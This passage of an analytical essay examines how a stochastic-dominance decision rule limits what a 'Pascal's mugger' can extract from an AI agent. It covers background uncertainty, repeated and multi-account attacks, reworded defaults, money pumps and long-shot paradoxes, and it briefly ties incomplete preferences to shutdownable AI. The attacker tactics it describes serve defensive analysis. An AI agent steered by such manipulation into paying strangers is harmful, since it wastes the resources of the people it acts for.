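If the alternative is saving one life for certain, and the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, Tarsney estimates that a long shot at an astronomical payoff can become compulsory once its probability reaches about one in a billion. The middle half of a Laplace distribution is about 1.39 × ρ wide, so the formula gives a threshold of 1.4 in a billion.

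Tarsney considers an estimate by Bostrom that the future might hold 10⁵² lives, and finds that raising the size of the prize from this number to infinity would hardly change the threshold. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the expected value would still be 10²² lives, but with a background of this width the agent could choose to save the one life instead.

The threshold applies to a demand of one life, but a mugger can ask for less. If ρ is a billion lives and the agent's credence is one in a trillion, the ceiling on the demand is a thousandth of a life. GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, estimates that its four top charities save a life for an average of between $3,500 and $5,500. At $5,000 a life, a thousandth of a life costs five dollars, the sum Yudkowsky's original mugger demanded.

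A promise of five billion lives is enough to oblige the agent to pay the mugger $4.97, and raising the promise to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would add only three cents. However sceptical the agent is, if its credence in the promise is above zero and its background is large-tailed, a sufficiently large promise will oblige it to pay some small sum.

The conversion into dollars assumes that the agent would otherwise have spent the money on saving lives at that price. The dollar amount also depends heavily on the credence. Yudkowsky was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having the necessary powers. At that credence, the agent wouldn't have to pay even a thousandth of a cent. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance at one in 10 quadrillion and valued his wallet at one happy day. If he cared about everyone's happiness equally and had the same billion-life background, he would have to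 give up at most about four minutes of happy life, so he could keep the wallet.

The rule therefore protects the agent well against large demands and poorly against small ones. An attacker with a plausible story might achieve a credence of one in a million, which would put the ceiling at 1,000 lives, or $5 million at the same price, still a large sum.

An agent is obliged to pay even five dollars on such terms only if it combines each offer with everything else it is unsure about, and people often don't. Mu and colleagues calculate that accepting a coin toss that wins $550 or loses $500 stochastically dominates declining it for anyone whose wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $7,785. They estimate that $100,000 in a stock index fund carries about twice that uncertainty over a year. Yet they cite a survey in which 71 percent of a US bank's clients, with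 median wealth above $10 million, turned down this coin toss. If such clients have background risk of this kind, either they violate stochastic dominance or they judge the gamble in isolation, which economists call narrow framing.

Narrow framing would also protect an agent from the mugger, because without a background the rule never requires it to pay. But the agent would lose the rule's guidance in ordinary choices too.

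### How the shape of the background matters

These figures assume a Laplace background distribution, but much heavier tails make little difference. When the credence p is small, the ceiling is about 0.72 times p times the interquartile range for a Laplace background. The same method gives a multiplier of about 0.69 for a Cauchy background.

Under a normal background, any payment lowers the chance of finishing at or above some extremely low total, so the ceiling is zero. Mu and colleagues show that this holds for thin-tailed backgrounds generally. For the same reason, the rule never requires a gamble with a possible loss under these backgrounds, however favourable the gamble is. The rule therefore never requires an agent with a normal background to pay a mugger, but it also permits the agent to refuse to pay 5 units for a 99.9 percent chance of a million.

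Agents whose losses somebody else absorbs beyond a certain point are an exception. For example, the owners of a company that can go bankrupt lose no more once its value reaches zero. Mu and colleagues prove that such a floor makes the extreme left tail irrelevant, so even a normally distributed background can make favourable gambles compulsory. Paying a mugger can become compulsory for the same reason. If the floor lies three standard deviations below the mean, the most an attacker can obtain is about 0.3 × p × σ, where p is a small credence and σ is the standard deviation.

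A background with a lowest possible value still protects the agent, because paying can leave the agent below that value. Limited liability removes this protection because paying can no longer push the agent below the floor.

Switching to second-order dominance, the version for cautious agents, would not lower the maximum an attacker can obtain, because the agent would still have to make every payment that first-order dominance requires. Mu and colleagues find that making a favourable gamble dominant in the second order takes no more background risk than in the first, and sometimes less.

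### The price of a lower ceiling

Since the ceiling is roughly p × ρ, a narrower background would protect the agent better. But the rule would then settle fewer ordinary choices. Consider a choice between 1 unit for certain and a probability q of 2 units. An expected-value maximiser takes the gamble whenever q is above one half. With a Laplace background, Mu and colleagues' test implies that the dominance rule requires the gamble once q reaches

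1 / (1 + e^(−1/ρ)).

The table sets this threshold beside the ceiling on muggings.

| Scale of the background ρ | q at which the gamble is compulsory | Ceiling if p is 0.01 | Ceiling if p is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.010 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.50025 | 10.05 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 billion | 0.50000000025 | 10.05 million | 0.001 |
| Expected value | above 0.5 | none | none |

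Except when the scale ρ is very small, the gap between q and one half is about 1/(4ρ). The gap times the ceiling is then about p/4, which doesn't depend on ρ. Halving the gap therefore doubles the ceiling, and changing ρ can't reduce both.

The tradeoff is less severe than it sounds, because the ceiling is multiplied by p and the gap isn't. Suppose an agent's ordinary decisions involve stakes of s, and ρ is 25 times s. The rule then requires the agent to give up a certain s for a chance of 2s once that chance reaches 51 percent, which is strict enough for most purposes. If the agent's credence in a mugger's promise is one in a trillion, the most the rule could require it to pay is a forty-billionth of s.

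On Tarsney's account, designers can't choose ρ freely to get this otherwise attractive compromise, because ρ describes what the agent is actually unsure about. An agent that cares about the whole world would have to ignore its evidence to keep ρ small. A purchasing agent that cares only about one company's budget has narrower background uncertainty, so its ceiling is lower, measured in the units of that budget.

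### Repeated offers

The ceiling limits each payment, but it doesn't limit the total if many strangers make offers and their chances of keeping their promises are independent. For any one offer, the others only add independent background noise, which, as Pomatto and colleagues show, never undoes dominance. An agent that must pay one of these strangers must therefore pay them all.

Nor does it help to consider the offers as a package. If n strangers each have a chance p of keeping an unlimited promise, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Putting this into the formula gives a ceiling for the package of

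−ρ × ln((1 − p)ⁿ) = n × (−ρ × ln(1 − p)),

which is exactly n times the ceiling for a single offer. A million strangers, each with a credence of one in a trillion, could collect $5 million between them from the agent with the billion-life background.

A single attacker who keeps coming back is in a weaker position. All his promises depend on whether he has the powers he claims. After the first payment, the agent already stands to gain if the attacker is honest, and the second offer would benefit it in exactly the same circumstances. The agent's other prospects are no longer independent of the offer, so it can't treat them all as background.

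The calculation has to include the first promise. Suppose it was for a₁. In the worlds where the attacker is honest, the agent is already better off by a₁, so a further reward does little for its chance of reaching any ordinary total. In all the other worlds, the second payment is simply a loss. For a Laplace background and small p, the most the agent must pay the second time is about

p × ρ × e^(−a₁/ρ).

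If the first promise was ten times ρ, the second ceiling is about 1/22,000 of the first. An attacker who starts with an enormous promise therefore has almost no leverage left.

The attacker could begin with small promises instead, but that wouldn't raise the total he could obtain. Because stochastic dominance is transitive, if each payment in a series dominated stopping, the whole series would dominate refusing at the outset. The sum of the payments would therefore have to be below the ceiling for a single offer. At a credence of one in a trillion, he can require the agent to pay five dollars in total, whether in one payment or a thousand.

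This protection depends on the agent keeping a record of earlier deals. Without one, it treats every offer as the first and must pay up to $5 each time. An attacker could also use a thousand accounts to pose as a thousand strangers. If the agent believed their chances were independent, it would have to pay up to $5,000.

But promises of astronomical rewards from different strangers are rarely independent, even when the strangers have never met, because none can come true unless it is possible for someone to have the power to deliver such rewards. If the agent's credence in that shared premise is one in a billion, the probability that at least one promise comes true is at most one in a billion, however many strangers there are. Together, they can then require payments worth at most about one life, or $5,000. An agent that recognises the shared premise can therefore limit how much it loses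 to all such muggers combined.

Facing a long series of decisions is a much weaker reason to pay muggers than to take ordinary gambles. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that when people consider the larger series to which each decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for ordinary gambles, where gains and losses have a chance to average out. But an agent that accepts a million independent muggers' offers, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a payoff, still has a 999,999 in a million chance of getting nothing.

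### An attacker who widens the background

The ceiling depends on ρ as well as p, and doubling ρ doubles what an attacker can demand. He can therefore try to increase the agent's uncertainty about the world instead of its trust in him. For example, he might send it articles arguing that the universe is far larger than the agent thought, or that insects can suffer, before making his offer.

Adding to the agent's background uncertainty can help the attacker and never hurts him, as long as the added uncertainty is independent of the offer. Extra independent noise never undoes stochastic dominance, so the agent must still make every payment it already had to make, and may have to make new ones. If the same story both widens the background uncertainty and makes the promise more believable, the agent can't count all the added uncertainty as background, so the attacker does better with a story unrelated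 to his powers.

The agent will seldom believe such a story outright, and partial belief turns out to help him surprisingly little. Suppose the agent gives credence w to a wide Laplace background with scale ρ₂ and keeps the rest on its original one with scale ρ₁, both centred on the same point. For small demands, the condition derived above is hardest to meet at the centre, and the ceiling becomes

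p / ((1 − w)/ρ₁ + w/ρ₂).

Suppose ρ₁ is 1,000 and ρ₂ is a billion. If the attacker persuades the agent to give the wide background a credence of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty rises about a hundred thousandfold. The ceiling rises by only 1 percent, from p × 1,000 to p × 1,010, because most of the probability is still concentrated near the centre, where a small loss is most likely to make a difference. The attacker would need a credence of 90 percent to raise the ceiling tenfold.

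Agents with thin-tailed backgrounds are more exposed to this tactic. An agent with a normal background is not required to pay a mugger anything. Suppose that background has a standard deviation of 1,000, and the attacker persuades the agent that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the correct background is vastly wider and has large tails. The same kind of calculation puts the agent's new ceiling at about p × 230, so some payments become compulsory. A doubt that small would hardly affect an agent whose tails were already large. Tarsney thinks any reasonable agent should already have this doubt.

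An attacker with real resources could create uncertainty as well as talk about it. Someone who controlled Methuselah's magic box, for example, could make Methuselah accept gambles that he was previously free to refuse. But the box must be able to deliver gains and losses on the scale of the background uncertainty the attacker wants to create. If the attacker only claims to have such a box, the agent can assign the claim a low credence, and the ceiling hardly changes.

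## What the agent does when the rule permits both options

An attacker who asks for more than the ceiling can no longer oblige the agent to pay, but the rule still permits the agent to pay five units or five million, as long as p × a exceeds c. The agent has to either pay or refuse. Without a tie-break rule, something else will settle the choice, perhaps the order in which a message lists the options, and an attacker who discovers this factor can exploit it.

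### Four ways to break the tie

Expected value is the obvious way to choose between permitted options, because it ranks nearly everything. But it makes the agent fully vulnerable to the mugging again, as it did for Razdan's agent, and when expected values are finite, the dominance rule no longer makes any difference. Razdan also lists pure dominance among the defences that block the attack, and faults it only for leaving many other choices undecided. But it leaves the mugging undecided too, so it does not block the attack until somebody adds a rule for refusing.

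The agent could instead break ties with a bounded utility function. Suppose utility equals payoff for losses and small gains, but levels off towards a limit of 1,000 for larger gains. A one-in-a-trillion chance of any reward is worth at most a billionth of a unit, so the agent refuses to pay 5. At a credence of 1 percent, it would pay up to about 10, which is also roughly the most that dominance can require when a Laplace background has a scale of 1,000. The function needs a lower limit too, or the attacker can threaten a big enough loss. As with expected value, adding the dominance rule to this tie-break never changes the agent's choice, so its protection comes entirely from the limits.

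Tossing a coin is worse, because the agent would pay half the time, and an attacker who promises enough can ask for everything the agent has. If the agent refuses, he can ask again. Weighting the coin towards refusal only delays the attacker, since an agent that pays one time in a thousand has a 63 percent chance of paying at least once in a thousand requests. The agent could toss once and apply the result to every similar offer, but then half of all such agents would always pay.

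Refusing by default stops a simple mugging above the ceiling, so it seems the natural choice for an agent that strangers can talk to. But nothing in a prospect marks it as the default, so the agent has to identify the default from a description of its situation, and the attacker may have written that description.

Suppose the attacker tells a purchasing agent that it already has a subscription, which will charge it 5 units tonight unless it cancels, and that cancelling forfeits an enormous reward. The agent can still keep its 5 units or give them up for a tiny chance of the reward, but now an agent that leaves things as they are pays the 5 units.

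Designers could define the default as whatever leaves the agent with what it held before the stranger made contact. That defeats the notice, provided the attacker can't alter the agent's records. They could also tell the agent to pick the option with the better worst case, which doesn't depend on how anyone words the offer. Refusing guarantees 0 and paying guarantees only −5, so the agent refuses. But the attacker can switch from a promise to a threat. If he says he will destroy something worth a trillion units, the agent could lose a trillion by refusing but at most 5 by paying, so it pays no matter how unlikely it thinks the threat is.

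An agent that refuses by default also turns down some good gambles. Tarsney's long shot has an even chance of causing one death and a small chance of saving 2,000 lives. If that small chance is 0.002, which is below the rule's threshold with his Laplace background, the gamble still saves a net 3.5 lives on average, but the rule doesn't rank the options, so the agent declines. If it declined a thousand independent gambles like this, it would give up an 86 percent chance of at least one success. One success would save 2,000 lives, while the whole series would cause about 500 deaths.

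The agent can even turn down a certain gain. Suppose one ticket costs 1 and pays 3 if a coin lands heads, and another costs 1 and pays 3 if the same coin lands tails. Each ticket alone might lose 1, so without background uncertainty an agent that considers them one at a time declines both, even though buying both would guarantee a profit of 1.

### Buying the ticket and selling it back

If an agent has no settled way to break ties, a mugger can also leave it certainly worse off through two trades that the rule permits. Suppose he sells the agent a ticket for 5 that entitles the holder to 10 trillion, and the agent's credence that he will honour it is one in a trillion. He then offers to buy the ticket back for 1.

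| What the agent does | Payoff if the mugger is honest | Payoff if he is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Buys it and keeps it | 10 trillion − 5 | −5 |
| Buys it and sells it back | −4 | −4 |

The rule permits the agent to buy, as in any mugging. It also permits the agent to sell, because selling guarantees −4, while keeping the ticket will probably leave it at −5 but might bring the reward. An agent that buys and then sells is certain to lose 4, and refusing at the start dominates this outcome.

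Background uncertainty doesn't remove the trap. With a Laplace background whose scale is a billion, the ceiling for this ticket is a thousandth of a unit, so the agent may sell it for 1. The agent may also buy it for 5, because the ticket's expected value is 10 and refusing it therefore can't dominate buying it at that price.

An expected-value maximiser would also buy the ticket, but wouldn't sell it for less than 10. The mugger therefore makes 5 from the maximiser and 4 from the permissive agent, which doesn't count in favour of expected value. But the maximiser always holds something it ranks above what it gave up, while the permissive agent ends up with something it ranks below what it started with.

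Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and use money pumps to argue that the preferences that lead to them are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) analyses one with the same structure, in which the agent has a preferential gap between two options: it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Any small improvement to one option would sway an indifferent agent, but may not sway an agent with a preferential gap, just as the ticket remains unranked against both 0 and −4.

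The agent may decline at either step of this pump, so its preferences don't force it to lose. Gustafsson thinks this makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might only swap one good for another. But this gives the agent little protection here, because the mugger swaps a promise he doesn't intend to keep. He is better off if the agent stops halfway than if it goes on.

Looking ahead offers some protection. If the agent knows about both trades, it can see that buying might lead to −4 and can't lead to anything it prefers to 0. A cautious agent therefore refuses the ticket. Gustafsson, however, has a longer pump that exploits this caution. Adapted to the mugging, it consists of four offers that the mugger announces in advance:

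1. The agent can pay 1, and he will go away.
2. If it declines, it can pay 2, and he will go away.
3. If it declines again, it can buy the ticket for 5.
4. If it declines that, it must either buy the ticket for 6 or keep its money.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where the rule permits both choices, so it might buy the ticket for 6. To avoid that, it would take the ticket for 5 at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between losing 2 and having the ticket for 5. The rule doesn't rank these two outcomes, so the agent might lose 2. To avoid that, it pays 1 at the start, although it could have declined every offer and lost nothing. Gustafsson notes that an exploiter could make the first payment ruinous by adding earlier rounds.

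### Remembering and planning

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a policy that lets the agent safely say no all four times. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it turned down the ticket at 5, it will not then buy it at 6. In the two-step version, buying the ticket meant turning down 0, so the agent can't accept −4 later.

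Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Gustafsson objects to letting past options count. When the mugger offers 1 for the ticket, the agent can no longer have its original money back, so the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. The agent can only choose between −4 and the ticket, and it prefers neither. He concludes that if anything was irrational, it was buying the ticket. This is a fair point about what is rational, but Thornley is asking what capable artificial agents will do. They have a good reason to adopt a policy that protects them and leaves them no worse off by their own standards.

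The assumption about knowing the trades is harder to meet. Suppose the agent buys the ticket for 5 and then learns that the mugger is a fraud, and a collector offers 1 for the ticket. The agent should sell. But the policy, read literally, forbids both selling and keeping the ticket, because selling leaves the agent at −4 and keeping leaves it at −5, both worse than the 0 it turned down.

An agent can cope with such surprises by choosing between whole plans. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) has the agent compare plans that specify what it will do in each situation that might arise. At each choice, it considers the plans it still finds acceptable and rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. "Buy, then sell only if he turns out to be a fraud" passes this test, but "buy, then sell whatever happens" fails because refusing is better.

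Petersen proves that agents choosing this way avoid both pumps that force a loss and pumps that only permit one. They also don't pass up sure gains, so they would not decline both coin tickets. The proofs cover several styles of planning and extend to uncertainty, though for one style they assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

Gustafsson also objects to relying on plans. If the agent planned to keep its money and has reached the fourth offer, he thinks it can switch to the ticket at 6 without being irrational. Switching looked foolish only because a cheaper ticket was available, and it no longer is. Designers can accept this and still build an agent that sticks to its plan, even when departing from it would not be irrational.

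Another objection is that an agent which honours its earlier choices may gradually come to behave as if it had ranked every option. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Petersen also proves limits on how far the gaps in the agent's preferences can close when it meets options it had not foreseen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the proposal only moves all the trammelling to the first step.

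When an agent faces a mugger, which option it settles on matters more than when it settles. Both remedies forbid buying the ticket and selling it back, but neither forbids buying and keeping it, because no available plan dominates that one. An agent that follows either remedy can therefore still lose 5 to an ordinary mugging. It also needs a tie-break rule, which it must apply to whole plans.

These remedies weaken a common argument that capable AI systems will end up maximising expected utility because anything else would leave them open to exploitation. Thornley points out that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve exploitation, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume that preferences are already complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on Petersen's result to conclude that a rational agent need not be an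 expected-utility maximiser. If that is right, an agent that leaves the mugger's offer unranked doesn't have to start ranking it by expected value to avoid money pumps.

Some researchers want gaps in an AI system's preferences for a separate reason. Thornley proposed them as a way to build an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps lead agents into dominated strategies, and Petersen wrote the paper partly to answer them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects incomplete preferences with shutdown. It calls for an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its goals effectively. Such an agent would need protection from money pumps even if it never met a mugger.

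### Outcomes that resist ranking

Much of the philosophical dispute about incomplete preferences concerns cases where a person can't rank the outcomes themselves, such as a career in law and a career in poetry. In a mugging, every outcome is a number of units, so the agent can rank any two outcomes and only the gambles are unranked.

The earlier choice between two gambles on those careers, where the second adds a dollar to both salaries, is a version of Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening puzzle. Dominance favours the gamble with the extra dollar. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody discusses the objection that judging options by their prospects alone can, as in this case, require choosing an option that could not turn out better than the alternatives.

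Francis and Gustafsson reject the argument that the person should defer to her better-informed self, who has seen the coin and has no preference. Such deference would also rule out indifference between a prize on heads and the same prize on tails, because someone facing that choice knows that she won't be indifferent once she has seen the coin. Yet she should be indifferent now.

They also argue directly for dominance. A person is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she doesn't mind which side of a fair coin gives her which. She should be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, since the apple is better in every respect and all that matters is her chance of getting it. The same goes for an orange and poison. If her preferences are transitive and she ignores any state of the world in which her options agree, she must also be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and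 the orange, even if she can't rank them. She can then swap the prizes in the unsweetened gamble without loss, and after the swap the sweetened gamble is better on both heads and tails.

This puzzle can't arise in a mugging, because when payoffs are numbers, dominance never requires an option that isn't better in any state.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a puzzle that doesn't depend on which side of the coin gives which prize. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks, but she has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of one while losing two of the other. Lederman offers her a coin toss, which he calls the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly take for certain, but she doesn't prefer either outcome of the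 toss to what she has.

A principle called Negative Dominance says she shouldn't prefer the game. It allows a preference for one gamble over another only if some prize of the first is preferable to some prize of the second. Lederman finds this natural, and then shows that it conflicts with independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He assumes that Mira is neutral about risk when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake. The argument runs as follows:

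- An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to her, and the same is true of marbles. A four-sided die that gives one of these four results is therefore worth nothing either.
- Lederman improves two faces of the die. If she loses four matchsticks she also gains four marbles, and if she loses four marbles she also gains four matchsticks. The die is now worth having.
- Two faces now give her four marbles and cost her either four matchsticks or none, which is as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The improved die is therefore exactly as good as the Hard Game, and she must prefer the game after all.

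Lederman isn't sure which principle to give up. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), his formal companion paper, proves that one can consistently keep Negative Dominance by weakening independence. Francis and Gustafsson would drop Negative Dominance. They imagine a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5. The job is better than the package's average in both pay and holiday. Somebody could reasonably prefer the job to the mystery package without preferring it to either of the package's possible results. The example is persuasive because she can say exactly what she gains by her preference.

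This dispute doesn't settle whether an agent should pay a mugger. Either paying or refusing might turn out better, so Negative Dominance allows the agent to prefer either one.

### From outcomes to gambles

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use Negative Dominance to argue that outcomes are comparable. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better, and that slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both get the improved artist's life on heads and both become bankers on tails.

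Each person has a better prospect under the second lottery, which suggests that it is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this inference Personal Good. But if the lives are incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better. To keep both principles, one has to give up the claim that the lives are incomparable.

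A victim of Pascal's mugging could accept all of this, since it concerns only outcomes. But the paper's next result threatens the permissive rule, even though Tarsney co-wrote the paper. The result is that if populations are completely ranked, so are gambles over them, at least when the gambles have finitely many outcomes and the probabilities are fractions.

The proof starts with a coin toss between two populations and replaces each with an equally good one, so that nobody belongs to both. It then moves everyone to heads and leaves tails empty. Each person still has a one-half chance of the same life, so by Personal Good the new gamble is exactly as good as the old one. If a second gamble is rearranged the same way, the two differ only in their populations on heads, and the gamble with the better population is better. Every pair of such gambles is therefore ranked, and a rule can't permit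 both options unless they are equally good. If a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, this ranking is the same as ranking by expected value, and the agent has to pay the mugger.

The proof assumes transitivity, stochastic dominance, Personal Good and a principle that any sufficiently large group of people could realise a given amount of value. Personal Good is the most questionable of these assumptions. Egalitarians have long had reason to reject it because it ignores how equal the result will be. It can also conflict with stochastic dominance when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

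Tarsney and colleagues give an example in which the world might contain one person, or three, or seven, and so on. Everyone has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, yet bad lives outnumber good ones by one whatever happens. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the gamble worse for each person but certain to be better in total. They grant that this arguably makes the principle less compelling in finite cases too, and they consider their argument for ranking every gamble weaker than their argument for ranking every outcome.

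The result also applies only to agents that rank populations by the lives in them. A purchasing agent that counts money has no people whose chances it could rearrange, so the proof doesn't rank the gambles that the rule leaves unranked.

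## Arguments that refusing long shots is inconsistent

A tie-break rule of always refusing will protect an agent's money from most muggers. But several philosophers argue that anyone who turns down every long shot must also make choices that look worse than handing five dollars to a stranger. Their arguments don't assume that the agent should maximise expected value, so rejecting expected value maximisation does not answer them.

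Proponents of these arguments also distrust the intuition that refusing long shots is obviously right. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 percent as zero, their feeling that a one-in-a-trillion chance can't matter is weak evidence for refusing long shots.

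### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

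Larger steps lead to the same result in fewer trades. Suppose an agent has 1 unit for certain, and each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and its probability by 0.99.

| Trades accepted | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,750 | 10²'⁷⁵⁰ | 1 in a trillion |

The last row is a mugging, because the agent has given up a sure unit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something enormous. If the agent would refuse that deal from a stranger but considers each trade an improvement, its preferences are inconsistent. To refuse the deal consistently, it has to decline at least one of the 2,750 trades.

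The opponent can't escape by asking the devil for more. If some larger payoff would persuade the agent at every step, the devil can offer that payoff and the argument runs as before. So at some step the opponent must say that no payoff, however large, makes up for a 1 percent cut in the probability. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for ranking such prospects has one of three unwelcome features:

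- **Recklessness:** as in fanaticism, a large enough finite payoff outweighs any sure one, however unlikely it is.
- **Timidity:** however strictly one defines a slight difference in probability, there is some payoff that is no worse than any finite payoff with a slightly smaller probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Timid agents stop trading at different points. An agent whose utility levels off towards 1,000 might refuse the sixth trade, while one that treats probabilities below one in a million as zero refuses the 1,375th.

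The stochastic dominance rule is also timid, because "no worse" includes options the rule doesn't rank. Without background uncertainty, the rule doesn't rank each ticket against the next, just as it doesn't rank paying against refusing. The agent may therefore stop at any ticket or trade all the way down.

Background uncertainty makes the early trades compulsory. The following condition comes from the same comparison that gave the ceiling on a mugger's demand, and is not a published result. With a Laplace background of scale ρ, the agent must trade away a ticket worth x if

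e^(−x/ρ) ≥ 0.99 × e^(−10x/ρ) + 0.01.

The ticket's probability cancels out, so only its payoff matters, and the condition holds until x reaches about 4.6 × ρ. If ρ is a billion, then under the rule the agent must accept the first ten trades but may refuse the eleventh. An agent that refuses whenever the rule allows would stop there, with a 90 percent chance of 10 billion units. Stopping there seems sensible, but the agent would also have to refuse the eleventh trade if the devil offered 3↑↑↑↑3 units.

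One might defend this by saying that even a small cut in the chance of a very large payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle in which the payoff is already unlikely. A machine will save 1,000 lives if a certain ticket wins, which has a 10 percent chance. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, except that 1 percent of the time it will malfunction and save 999. A second adjustment raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such adjustments, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if it malfunctions.

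A theory that ranks this final machine no higher than the original must reject one of the adjustments. Yet each adjustment loses at most one life if an unlikely malfunction occurs, and otherwise saves ten times as many. Without background uncertainty, an agent that breaks ties by protecting the chance of saving all 1,000 would reject the first adjustment. With background uncertainty of a billion lives, the dominance rule requires the first adjustment and several more, so the agent would refuse an adjustment only when the number of lives was much larger.

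The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. People can do that case by case, but a program needs instructions about when to set the calculation aside and what to do then. If those instructions rank the devil's tickets, the same trilemma applies to them.

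### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism. He therefore adds an argument based on a principle he calls Scale Independence. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number.

Suppose an agent won't give up 1,000 units for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. Wilkinson asks whether it would give up some smaller amount at the same odds. If it would give up 1 unit for a large enough prize, it violates Scale Independence, because multiplying all the payoffs in that choice by 1,000 gives the choice it refused.

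Suppose instead that the agent wouldn't give up any sure amount, even a millionth of a unit, for a one-in-a-million chance of any payoff. Consider a list of probabilities from one in a million up to 1, as closely spaced as you like. For at least one pair of neighbours on the list, the agent must deny that any payoff at the lower probability, however large, is better than any positive payoff at the higher one, however small. Otherwise it could move down the list through a series of trades, each for something better, and end up with the long shot it refuses. So it must deny that a vast number of lives at one probability is better than a tiny amount of value at another, even if nobody could measure the difference between the two probabilities. Wilkinson thinks this sensitivity is absurd, and points out that no real agent has credences precise enough to apply such a ranking.

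The dominance rule satisfies Scale Independence, since multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option is likelier to reach each level. The sensitivity objection still applies to the rule, but in a weaker form. Without background uncertainty, the rule never ranks the vast payoff against a sliver of it at a slightly higher probability, so its verdict doesn't jump at any particular probability. Wilkinson argues that losing a little probability must then be as bad as losing nearly all the value. That follows if the two options are equally good, but not if they are unranked.

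Scale matters again once the agent has background uncertainty, because that uncertainty stays the same size when the stakes change. For example, multiplying both a mugger's demand and his promise by ten can raise the demand above the ceiling on compulsory payments, which makes paying optional.

An agent that always refuses is in a worse position, because without background uncertainty it keeps a hundredth of a unit rather than accept a 99.9999 percent chance of a fortune. Its ranking changes abruptly when the fortune goes from almost certain to certain. Its designers could tell it to refuse only below a chosen probability, but then its ranking would change abruptly at that probability. They could instead let the size of the payment matter and give up Scale Independence. This is a small concession for an agent that handles money, since Wilkinson accepts that an extra dollar can be worth less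 to someone who already has many. He objects to applying the same idea to value itself, where by definition each unit adds as much as the last.

### Distant galaxies and ancient cities

The next group of arguments concerns events the agent can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a timid agent's choices here must depend on lives in another galaxy. The table gives an example built from one of the devil's trades. Each column is a possible state of the world, and the entries are numbers of happy lives.

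| | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 9 million | 0 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Another galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| X plus the galaxy | 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus the galaxy | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y, since it has 99 times the chance of creating nine times as many lives. The agent's choice does not affect the lives in the other galaxy. But once the agent counts them, Y gives a 50 percent chance of 1 million lives and X gives a 49.5 percent chance of 10 million, which is the kind of trade the devil offers. If distant lives should make no difference, X must still be better, and applying that reasoning to every such trade leads to recklessness. A timid agent must therefore say that, for some numbers of this kind, the distant lives change which option is better.

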